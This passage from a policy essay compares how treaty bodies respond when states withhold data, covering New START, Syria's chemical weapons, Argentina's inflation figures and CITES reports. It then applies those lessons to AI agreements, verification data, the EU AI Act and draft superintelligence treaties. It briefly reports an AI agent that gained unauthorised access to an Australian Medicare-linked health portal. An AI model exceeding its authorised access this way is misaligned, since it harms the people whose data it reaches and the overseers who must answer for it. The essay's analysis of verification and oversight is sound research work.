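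In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty on both counts. Russia rejected the finding on 8 February in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) and complained that Washington had made the dispute public after disregarding Russia's private explanations. President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. Russia formally notified the United States a week later and stopped sending treaty data and notifications the same day. It promised to stay within the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

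The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes a response in two stages. On 30 March, after confirming that Russia would not send its half-yearly data, the United States withheld its own. On 1 June it also stopped sending notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and said it would not provide telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. It told Russia about these measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. Like Russia, it continued to announce launches and large exercises under older agreements.

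### Whose legal case was stronger?

Russia accused the United States of a material breach, partly on the ground that travel restrictions had prevented Russia from inspecting on equal terms. The United States answered that it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022, and that Russia had not announced a team since February 2020. American officials added that inspectors could take commercial flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Russia would have had better evidence if it had tried to send a team and the Americans had turned it away.

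Russia's other ground, that the United States had exceeded the numerical limits, was stronger. Russia objected mainly that the United States had stopped counting submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers that, according to the United States, could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia had long said that it could not confirm some of these conversions. In March 2023 the United States reported exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum, so wrongly excluding even one would have put it over the limit. This was a technical question for the Consultative Commission to settle, but Russia was refusing to meet there.

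Russian officials also relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. They argued that Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, reports that two of the treaty's American negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, replied that aid to Ukraine neither affected the basis of the treaty nor transformed Russia's remaining obligations under it. Their reply is persuasive because counting warheads and receiving inspectors were the same tasks as before, even if Russia was much less willing to do them.

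The American case was strongest on the refused inspection. The treaty allows temporary exemptions, but the United States said they were meant for particular problems at particular sites, and Russia had named neither. The argument that Russia could not suspend a treaty that has no suspension clause is weaker. *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (Chatham House, 2023) notes that the Vienna Convention provides for suspension, and that a state can use the Convention's rules when a treaty says nothing on the subject. But Russia gave far less than the three months' notice in Article 65. It could respond that the United States has signed but never ratified the Convention, though it is awkward for a government to rely on some of its rules and reject others.

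The United States could also have claimed a material breach, since Russia had cut off almost everything needed to verify the treaty. By choosing countermeasures, it could still insist that the whole treaty bound Russia, including the limit on warheads. This was a sensible choice for a government that still wanted the treaty's limits, but it did not give the United States a court or other neutral body to decide who was right.

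### Did withholding data bring any back?

Russia never resumed providing data or notifications. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) adds that as late as December 2024 Russia reaffirmed the treaty's limits but declined to discuss American concerns about whether it was staying within them. The countermeasures therefore failed in their declared aim of getting Russia to comply.

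They did not cause the Russian refusal, because Russia had stopped first. From March to May 2023 the United States kept sending notifications although it received none. In May it also published the total numbers it had withheld in March, which were a small part of the full data. Neither these steps nor the stricter policy from June changed Russia's behaviour. Three months is a short test, but it gives little reason to think that Russia would have resumed if the United States had carried on.

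The countermeasures failed partly because they took little from Russia. Russia had not tried to inspect American sites for more than three years, so it lost nothing immediate when the United States revoked its inspectors' visas. The State Department acknowledged that the treaty did not oblige it to provide telemetry without an agreed exchange. Of the things the United States withheld, Russia had been receiving only the data and notifications, and it could learn much about American forces from published budgets and congressional debates. The United States had fewer substitutes for the Russian data.

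Russia also wanted far more in return than the treaty could offer. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks. Parsie concludes that Russia kept the treaty formally alive to use its compliance as leverage over American policy on the war. If so, it is hard to see how any proportionate countermeasure could have worked, because the United States would have had to withhold something worth as much to Russia as the outcome in Ukraine.

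Defenders of the American measures can point to another purpose. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said they would help ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to obey. That principle is reasonable, and other states might be more tempted to stop reporting if they could still receive everyone else's data. But it differs from the aim that makes countermeasures lawful, which is to bring the other side back into compliance. After June 2023 neither government was sending the other the treaty's data, so the policy had restored equality by ending the American half of the exchange.

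The launch notifications did continue, probably because they belonged to separate agreements that neither government brought into the dispute. They also help prevent either side from mistaking a test for an attack, which benefits both even when they are hostile.

The lost data mattered because Russia was so close to the limit. Its last declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. The United States judged that Russia had probably stayed within the limit in 2023. It thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of 2024, but was highly confident that there had been no large breach. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but cannot easily count the warheads inside a missile. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt. An American official said there was no evidence of Russian non-compliance.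 Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, calls this misleading if the United States could not monitor compliance, and she is right that finding no evidence means little when the United States had lost its main ways of finding any.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had said the previous September that he was willing to extend its limits, but President Trump refused. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) quotes Trump as calling the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". Russia's refusal to provide data made it easier for an American president to reject an extension that Russia said it wanted, though Trump had other objections, including China's absence from the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would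 do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject. By then neither had any duty under the treaty to provide data, so a countermeasure could no longer restore compliance.

### Syria: a penalty without an answer

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after the sarin attack on Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW has confirmed that the declared chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed. But from 2014, its experts found gaps when they compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews. Syria said that one plant had never made chemical weapons, but the evidence pointed to work on nerve agents there. Syria amended its declaration many times without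 resolving most of the gaps.

The penalty came after OPCW investigators found in April 2020 that the Syrian air force was responsible for sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. In July the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to set Syria a 90-day deadline. Syria had to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites where those used at Ltamenah were produced and stored, and resolve the open questions about its earlier declaration. It did not comply.

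On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in either body. It kept its duties under the Convention, including the duty to declare its weapons. Such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so Russia could vote against the suspension but not veto it. In November 2023 the Conference also recommended that parties stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment, by 69 votes to 10, with 45 abstentions.

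None of this persuaded President Bashar al-Assad's government to give a full account. Its vote in The Hague had never given it much influence, since a two-thirds majority could defeat it, and an honest declaration might have provided evidence to prosecute its own officials. The suspension did make the refusal official, in a decision supported by states from several regions. It also left Syria bound by the duty to disclose, which expulsion would have ended.

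Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors have been much more open. According to the OPCW, its staff visited 20 locations between March 2025 and March 2026, interviewed experts from the old programme and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026 Syrian officials handed over another 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. The new information supported the earlier conclusion that Assad's government had not disclosed the full extent of its programme. Samples from one undeclared site contained signs of nerve agents, and at least two of the places visited may need to be declared. The new authorities also provided access and documents for an investigation that blamed Assad's forces for a chemical attack on Kafr Zeita in 2016.

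Even so, only 7 of the 26 questions about the declaration had been resolved by March 2026. More than 100 locations may have had some connection with the programme, and Syria told the OPCW that it lacked the money and expertise to deal with them alone. Evidence can also be lost while a state is cooperating. In January 2026, OPCW staff travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that they had advised the authorities to keep in place, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them in December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. As in Iraq in 1991, destroying suspicious material without inspectors present also destroyed the best evidence of what it was.

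If Assad's government had behaved this way, other states would have suspected concealment. The new government's wider cooperation makes confusion more plausible, though not certain. The OPCW told all parties about the missing cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation. This seems a better response than a new penalty, because the authorities were already answering questions and mainly needed help to answer accurately. The case also shows a weakness of the 2021 decision, which tied the return of Syria's rights to completion of the measures that Assad had refused, because a successor willing to disclose everything it knows may still be unable to say where every weapon went.

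### Argentina's inflation figures

Some organisations outside arms control penalise bad reporting directly, without first having to find a more serious offence. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must give it economic data, including price indices and national income, under Article VIII of its founding agreement. The IMF must take account of members' varying ability to supply data, and it cannot demand details that would reveal the affairs of particular people or companies.

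In early 2007 Argentina's government replaced officials in charge of its consumer price index, and the official inflation rate soon fell well below independent estimates. For 2012 the government reported about 11 per cent, while private economists estimated near 25 per cent. The low official rate was politically useful to the government and reduced its payments on bonds linked to the index. The government also fined some economists who published higher figures.

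In February 2012 the IMF's Executive Board, which runs the Fund's daily business, gave Argentina 180 days to take specific steps to improve its data. In September it gave Argentina another three months. On 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure, the first in the IMF's history, and set a new deadline of 29 September. If Argentina still did nothing, the Board could declare it ineligible to borrow. After that, members holding 70 per cent of the votes could suspend Argentina's voting rights, and an 85 per cent majority could expel it. Argentina had less than 1 per cent of the votes, so it could not stop the censure.

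Argentina introduced a new national index in February 2014. Its first monthly figure, a rise of 3.7 per cent for January, was far above those the government had been publishing. This was a partial improvement, since the official total for 2014 was about 24 per cent and private estimates were closer to 38. A new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt the statistics office, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016.

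The effect of the censure is hard to separate from Argentina's other motives. The government had repaid its IMF debt in 2006 and was not seeking a new IMF loan in 2013, so the most obvious threat, losing access to IMF loans, was less serious. But it was running short of foreign currency, and in 2014 it settled old debts with foreign governments to help regain access to credit. Lenders were unlikely to trust a country whose inflation figures the IMF had formally rejected. The censure therefore probably contributed to the 2014 price index, but the full repair of the statistics, like Syria's disclosures, came after a change of government. Good standing with the IMF proved valuable in 2018, when Argentina obtained an IMF loan of $50 billion, which was later increased.

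### Missing reports on wildlife trade

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), agreed in 1973, regulates trade in listed animals and plants, which exporting and importing countries control through permits. Each party must also report every year on the trade it has allowed, so that others can compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. They cannot make that comparison if either country sends no report.

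Under a rule from 2000, the CITES secretariat tells the Standing Committee, a group of parties that meets between the main conferences, which countries have sent no annual report for three years in a row. If a country has not adequately justified this, the Committee can recommend that all other parties stop trading with it in listed species, without anyone having to show that the country allowed smuggling. The recommendation is not strictly binding, but governments generally follow it by rejecting the country's permits. The Convention allows this because parties may always apply stricter rules of their own.

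The country can end the suspension by sending the missing reports, and many have done so, sometimes before it took effect. Suspension works best on countries whose exporters lose business at once and can complain to their own officials. It works poorly on a country with little legal wildlife trade or a barely functioning government. Somalia, for example, has remained under suspension for years. The justification clause and the three-year wait protect countries that need help with their paperwork, but they also let a country deliberately withhold reports for three years without consequence.

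### Why these penalties worked when others did not

The CITES penalty takes away something that the refusing state wants and that other parties can withhold with little harm to themselves. The IMF could likewise withhold credit and, more immediately, its judgement that a country's figures were reliable. Assad valued voting rights in the OPCW much less than his secrets, and Russia valued American data less than its freedom of action in Ukraine. An arms-control body could offer more valuable benefits, such as trade in controlled materials or technical assistance. But parties would have to agree on the penalty before they knew whom it would affect, because a state that profits from selling to the accused has a reason to object later.

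A clear trigger also makes it easier to act. It is easy to see that three annual reports are missing, so the Standing Committee needs little judgement. The IMF had a harder task because Argentina did send figures, and IMF staff had to show that they were wrong. The staff had other price data for comparison, and the Board specified what Argentina should correct. In the Syrian case, the Council likewise turned a long technical dispute into a list of demands with a deadline. A body that can say precisely what is missing has to guess less about what the state is hiding. However, if a rule counts only missing reports, states may send false or empty ones, and Argentina's conduct shows that somebody also has to check the contents.

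All three organisations could impose a penalty because the accused had no veto, but Syria's case shows that penalties did not always produce data. A two-party treaty such as New START cannot prevent a veto by holding a vote, since each side has one vote and considers the other the offender. Its parties would have to let an outsider decide whether a report was missing or an inspection had been refused. Washington and Moscow never gave anyone that role in their nuclear treaties, although in 2023 a third party could have confirmed, without seeing any secrets, that no Russian data had arrived.

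Penalties for non-reporting are most useful against governments that are careless or mildly reluctant. Most governments that miss a CITES report are disorganised and have little to hide, so a moderate penalty gives an official a reason to finish the work. Even Argentina risked only embarrassment and higher bond payments by reporting its true inflation rate. A government concealing weapons may expect disclosure to lead to an attack, prosecution or the loss of its main deterrent, and ordinary trade or voting penalties are unlikely to outweigh that.

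## AI agreements: who would be asked, and for what data

CITES and the IMF could penalise missing or false reports because their members had already accepted a duty to report. Governments have accepted very few such duties for AI. No AI agreement in force appears to oblige a state to answer another state's allegation. The closest arrangements are a new communication channel between the United States and China and a convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries.

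### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026 in New York, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two delegations also held a first dialogue on AI, which *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) describes as part of their regular trade consultations, so the officials who handle AI questions are also negotiating tariffs.

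The White House announced the result on 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, and China confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which describe a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is almost identical, except that the American statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese statement uses "AI".

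Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government's published statement sets a deadline for replying. If American officials used the channel to ask about a cyberattack by a Chinese company's software, Beijing could decline to answer without breaking any commitment it has published.

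Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA disagreed about what should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested sending one whenever an autonomous agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The two governments might exchange messages often under Triolo's threshold, but could leave a stolen database unreported under Chan's.

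Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A warning helps only if the state where the incident began knows about it and is willing to disclose it. Otherwise, the affected state may need to ask. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A denial without evidence would provide little assurance, because an attacker would also deny it.

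An existing communication line does not guarantee a conversation either. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November, on the 27th according to Taiwan's United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have published an outcome of the November round or any rules for the dialogue.

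Trump and Xi had already met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred in the same sentence to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", which are very different commitments. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. An accuser would therefore first have to establish what the other side had promised. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Trump also said that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, but he did not describe them (TVN24's *Trump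 i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support now. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". His objection applies more clearly to an international inspectorate than to a simple promise between two governments to answer each other's questions, so such a promise may still be possible.

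### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a legally binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how.

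Article 24 requires a party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which also decides their format. These are routine reports on laws and policies, and a party that suspects another cannot use the article to demand an account of a particular AI system by a certain date.

Article 29 requires parties to a dispute to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the Conference. The Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement and recommend how to interpret the convention, but it has no inspectors and cannot order anyone to produce evidence. This procedure resembles Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention before the review conferences added a timetable.

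Article 26 is more useful. It requires every party to have effective domestic oversight bodies with the powers and resources to do their work. If a government lacks information that a company holds, these bodies could obtain it. But the convention does not entitle other parties to see what the bodies find, although Article 25 encourages parties to exchange information.

The convention also excludes the matters most likely to lead to a serious accusation. It does not apply to national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. A government accused of secretly training a military model could therefore reply, probably correctly, that the convention does not apply.

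The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By mid-2025 more than a dozen governments and the European Union had signed, but none had ratified. The United States signed in 2024, and China has not signed. States that ratify the convention take on only a duty to seek a settlement, which is much weaker than a duty to answer an allegation.

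### The data an inquiry would need

If governments agreed to limit AI development and one suspected another of a breach, it might ask how many specialised chips the other state's companies had, where those chips were, how much electricity the companies used, and which AI models they had trained. The table lists the main types of data, including the activity records that an inquiry into an incident would need.

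| Data | Who usually holds it | What disclosure could expose | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of AI chips | The chips' owner and the data-centre operator; makers and export officials know about sales | Computing capacity, business plans, targets for sabotage | Partly: satellites can find large sites but cannot count the chips inside |
| Power use | The operator and its electricity supplier | The size and timing of the work | Fairly well for large sites on a public grid, less well for those with their own generators |
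| Training logs | The developer | Training methods, data sources and costs | Hardly at all without access to the developer's computers |
| Evaluation results | The developer, sometimes outside testers or a government institute | Dangerous abilities and gaps in a model's safeguards | Often for a released model, because others can repeat the tests; seldom for an unreleased one |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The developer and any cloud company that stores them | The model itself, since anyone with a copy can run it | No, unless the developer has published them |
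| Records of an agent's actions | The developer or its customer; the victim's computers hold part | Users' private data and security methods | Partly, from the victim's own logs |

A site's power use gives a rough limit on the number of chips it can run. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site drawing 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 of them. If its owner declared 20,000, other governments would have good reason to ask what else was using the power. The owner might have an innocent answer, such as ordinary cloud services. The estimate would also be wrong for newer chips, which do more calculations for each unit of energy.

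Training logs can be compared with the same figures. Developers measure a training run by its total number of calculations, which is the number of chips multiplied by the speed each achieves and the running time. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the format commonly used for training and might average 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips running for 90 days would do about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the developer claimed the run had lasted 30 days, the reported total would be about 10²⁵. Electricity records might show that the chips had stayed busy for the other 60 days, but could not easily show whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions.

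Logs can also be false. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that developers save copies of a model during training and that inspectors repeat short stretches of the run to check whether the result matches the next saved copy. This would make a false log much harder to produce. Inspectors would also need access to the training data and some of the weights, which companies guard most closely, so companies would accept the method only with strong managed access.

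A developer can let inspectors check whether a model's weights have changed without handing the weights over. It can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and give it to a neutral body. Inspectors can later recalculate the hash on the developer's own computers and compare the two. But the hash does not show what the model can do, or whether the developer has another model that it never registered.

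Requests for data are more complicated when the data is spread across several countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. In such cases the developer may be in China, the computers in a second country and the operator's headquarters in a third. An accuser could obtain the electricity bill from one government and still need another's help to see the training log. Export licences help to count chips sold legally, but don't cover smuggled chips or those China makes itself.

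### When companies hold the records

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data about missiles they owned, so a party that stopped sending data could not blame a private firm. Most AI developers, however, are companies, and a government may know little about a training run unless the developer tells it. A government that says it has no records may be evading the request or telling the truth.

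Weapons treaties have dealt with private industry before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers companies that make chemicals with peaceful uses. Article VII requires each party to pass laws enforcing the Convention on its territory and to appoint a national authority. The companies report to that authority, which sends a declaration to the OPCW. Inspectors can then visit the plants.

So private ownership does not by itself prevent a treaty from working, but the treaty must oblige each state to collect data as well as disclose them. A clause requiring a state to share "available" information would cover only what officials already had. A stronger clause would require the state to make companies within its jurisdiction keep the records, and to obtain those records from them. Triolo similarly argues that, for the US–China channel, both governments would first need domestic rules that compel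 the major companies to report serious incidents.

AI would still be harder to cover than chemicals. A chemical plant stays where it is, and a declaration of its products and quantities may remain accurate for months, whereas a developer can copy a model to another country in hours and change it the same week. AI companies may also understand their records far better than any official who reads them. If a company hides something, its government may unknowingly pass on a false declaration, and other states could easily think the government lied.

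Under the law of state responsibility, a private company's act normally counts as the state's own only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. If a company breaks into a foreign computer without such involvement, its government has not committed the break-in. The government may still have broken a separate duty, such as a duty to regulate the company or to cooperate with an inquiry. If it had no such duty, the victim state could not take countermeasures against it, because countermeasures must respond to a breach by that government.

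### Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026 an agent built with OpenAI's technology gained access to an Australian government health-data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has acknowledged the breach, according to The Straits Times. The access reportedly took place on 18 June, and OpenAI became aware of it in August. The Australian government was reportedly told on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI became aware of it.

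For most of that time, Australia could not have asked anyone a useful question. Its officials did not know that an AI agent was involved, OpenAI apparently didn't know either, and nothing suggests that the US government did. A right to ask for clarification only helps a state that already suspects something. Australia would have needed better monitoring of its own portal, or a rule requiring OpenAI to check its agents' activity sooner.

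From August, OpenAI was the right party to question. It was likely to hold the agent's instructions, the record of its actions and the results of any internal inquiry. Australia's privacy regulator and police have powers over foreign companies that do business in the country, but enforcing a demand for records kept in California is harder. An agreement in force since January 2024 allows Australian investigators to send orders for electronic evidence directly to American providers. The US law behind the agreement bars foreign governments from targeting an American person or company with such an order. Australia could therefore use the agreement to investigate an Australian customer who had misused an OpenAI product, but not to investigate OpenAI.

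The police could also ask the US government for help. Both countries are parties to the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to assist each other's criminal investigations. Under Article 18, each party must have the power to order people and companies on its territory to produce computer data. This deals with absent records better than the AI convention does, because the American authorities would need to have the power to obtain them from OpenAI. But the police could use the convention only for a criminal investigation, and an agent's unintended break-in may not be a crime, since many computer offences require intent. The US could also refuse if it thought helping would harm its security or other essential interests, and requests often take months. China and Russia are not parties, so the convention would not help against companies there.

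Suppose instead that Australia had put its question to Washington under a treaty, and American officials had replied that they held no records. What Australia could do next would depend on the wording:

- Under a consultation clause like that of the Biological Weapons Convention, it could insist on a meeting. The Americans could attend, repeat their reply and claim to have cooperated.
- Under the wording of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the reply would be inadequate if it did not resolve the doubt. Australia could ask for more, though Washington might argue that it could not supply what it did not have.
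- If the treaty required each state to obtain records from its companies, the reply would be an admission that the United States had not done so. Australia would then have a breach to complain about even if it never learned what the agent had done.

General international law gives Australia a little more. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights, and that it cannot answer a request for an explanation just by saying that it does not know. But Albania was closely watching a narrow stretch of its own coast. The US government does not monitor every American data centre, so it could much more plausibly say that it knew nothing. Once it learned that an agent was still breaking into foreign systems, it would have much less excuse for letting the company continue.

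The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments agreed after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, is a better model. If an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state where it happened must immediately notify the countries at risk and supply listed facts, including the time, place and probable cause. It must also respond promptly to requests for more information, as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty covers accidents at private facilities under the state's jurisdiction. China and the United States both belong to the convention, so they have already accepted, for nuclear accidents, most of what their AI channel lacks.

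A similar AI convention might not have warned Australia any earlier, because the US government could not have notified Canberra until it heard from OpenAI. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, generally within 15 days of discovery. But its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and may not include a breach of a health database. An incident treaty would need a definition broad enough to cover every incident its parties wanted to hear about, and each party would need to require its companies to report under that definition.

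### The European Union's power over companies

The European Union can demand information from a developer without going through the developer's government. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. That documentation includes much of the data in the table, such as the computing power used for training, the known or estimated energy consumption and the results of evaluations. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which is something like a consultation.

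If the answer is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that fails to answer, refuses access to the model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

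These powers fill several gaps in the treaty procedures. The Commission decides whether an answer is good enough, and the company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. A company that replied on time with hundreds of pages but answered none of the questions, as Russia did in 2021, would risk a penalty for an incomplete reply. The Commission can also punish a refusal without proving that the model is dangerous.

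The power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission reportedly issued its first binding requests that month, so it was apparently willing to act early. A better test of its willingness will come when a large company withholds something valuable and the Commission has to decide whether to fine it.

The EU has this power because companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the market, so the Commission has somebody to write to and a business it can penalise. Australia could pass a similar law, but a company would lose less by leaving its far smaller market.

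No government has comparable authority over another. States are legally equal, and one cannot fine another or search its offices without its consent. EU members have accepted such authority among themselves, and the Court of Justice can fine them for ignoring its judgments, but they accepted this as part of a union that also gives them a common market and a share in making its laws. The United States and China have accepted nothing like it for AI, and Kratsios's remarks suggest that the US government would reject it.

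The Act also would not cover many activities that a treaty on dangerous AI would. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a powerful model solely for its own government would have no European sales to lose. European officials also could not enter a building in another country to collect records.

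The home state can also forbid the company to answer. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that received a European demand for data might therefore have to choose between a fine in Europe and a penalty at home. If the Chinese government withheld approval, it would in effect be the one refusing, but the Commission could still penalise only the company.

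Australia also could not simply rely on the European Commission to ask for the records. The Commission could question OpenAI about the Medicare breach if it needed the answer to judge whether the company was complying with European rules. But Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may share such information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, so Australia would need to conclude one before it could see the records.

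## Proposed AI treaty procedures tested on a case

Researchers have drafted treaties that would create the missing duty to answer another government's allegation about AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is one of the most detailed. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters concede that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

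Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computing used in training. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Parties must report runs above 10²² in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can forbid them. They must also declare every cluster (a group of linked chips) with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, and let the agency monitor it.

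### The timetable in Articles X to XII

Under Article XI, a party with a concern writes to the requested party and informs the agency. The requested party has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to provide clarification. The drafters chose a shorter deadline than the Chemical Weapons Convention's because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

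If the answer did not resolve the matter, the concerned party could take it to the agency's Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council, and the parties would elect ten more members from different world regions. Each member would have one vote and no veto, so neither China nor the United States could single-handedly block a decision about itself.

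The council can approve a challenge inspection by a majority. Under *Article X*, the requested party must then grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can change that limit.

If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the party to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Under Article XII, these actions are a last resort, so except in emergencies a party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly identify its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.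 But a party can act without the council's approval, on what it considers "credible evidence", and the council reviews the action afterwards.

### A version run by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It kept the deadlines, the 24-hour access rule and the limit of 20 inspections, but its council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.

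They partly make up for this by letting the two governments check each other directly. The agreement's technical body must pass all the information it receives to both governments, unfiltered. American and Chinese inspectors must also be present at any site where a run above 10²² calculations is planned, and must approve the run in writing before it starts. These rules work at declared sites, but the United States would have no inspectors at an undeclared site in China and would need China's vote to send any.

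Under New START, neither side needed a vote to inspect the other's declared bases. A two-party AI agreement could avoid a vote in the same way, by giving each government the right to 20 inspections a year. Opening an undeclared military site is a larger concession than opening a declared base, so both governments would probably insist on strict managed access. For a site in a third country, the two-member council might act faster than a council of 15, if both members agreed.

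### An undeclared cluster

Suppose satellite images show a large building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment at a site missing from the agency's register. Analysts estimate it could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty party asks about it, and the requested party replies on day 5 that the site is military.

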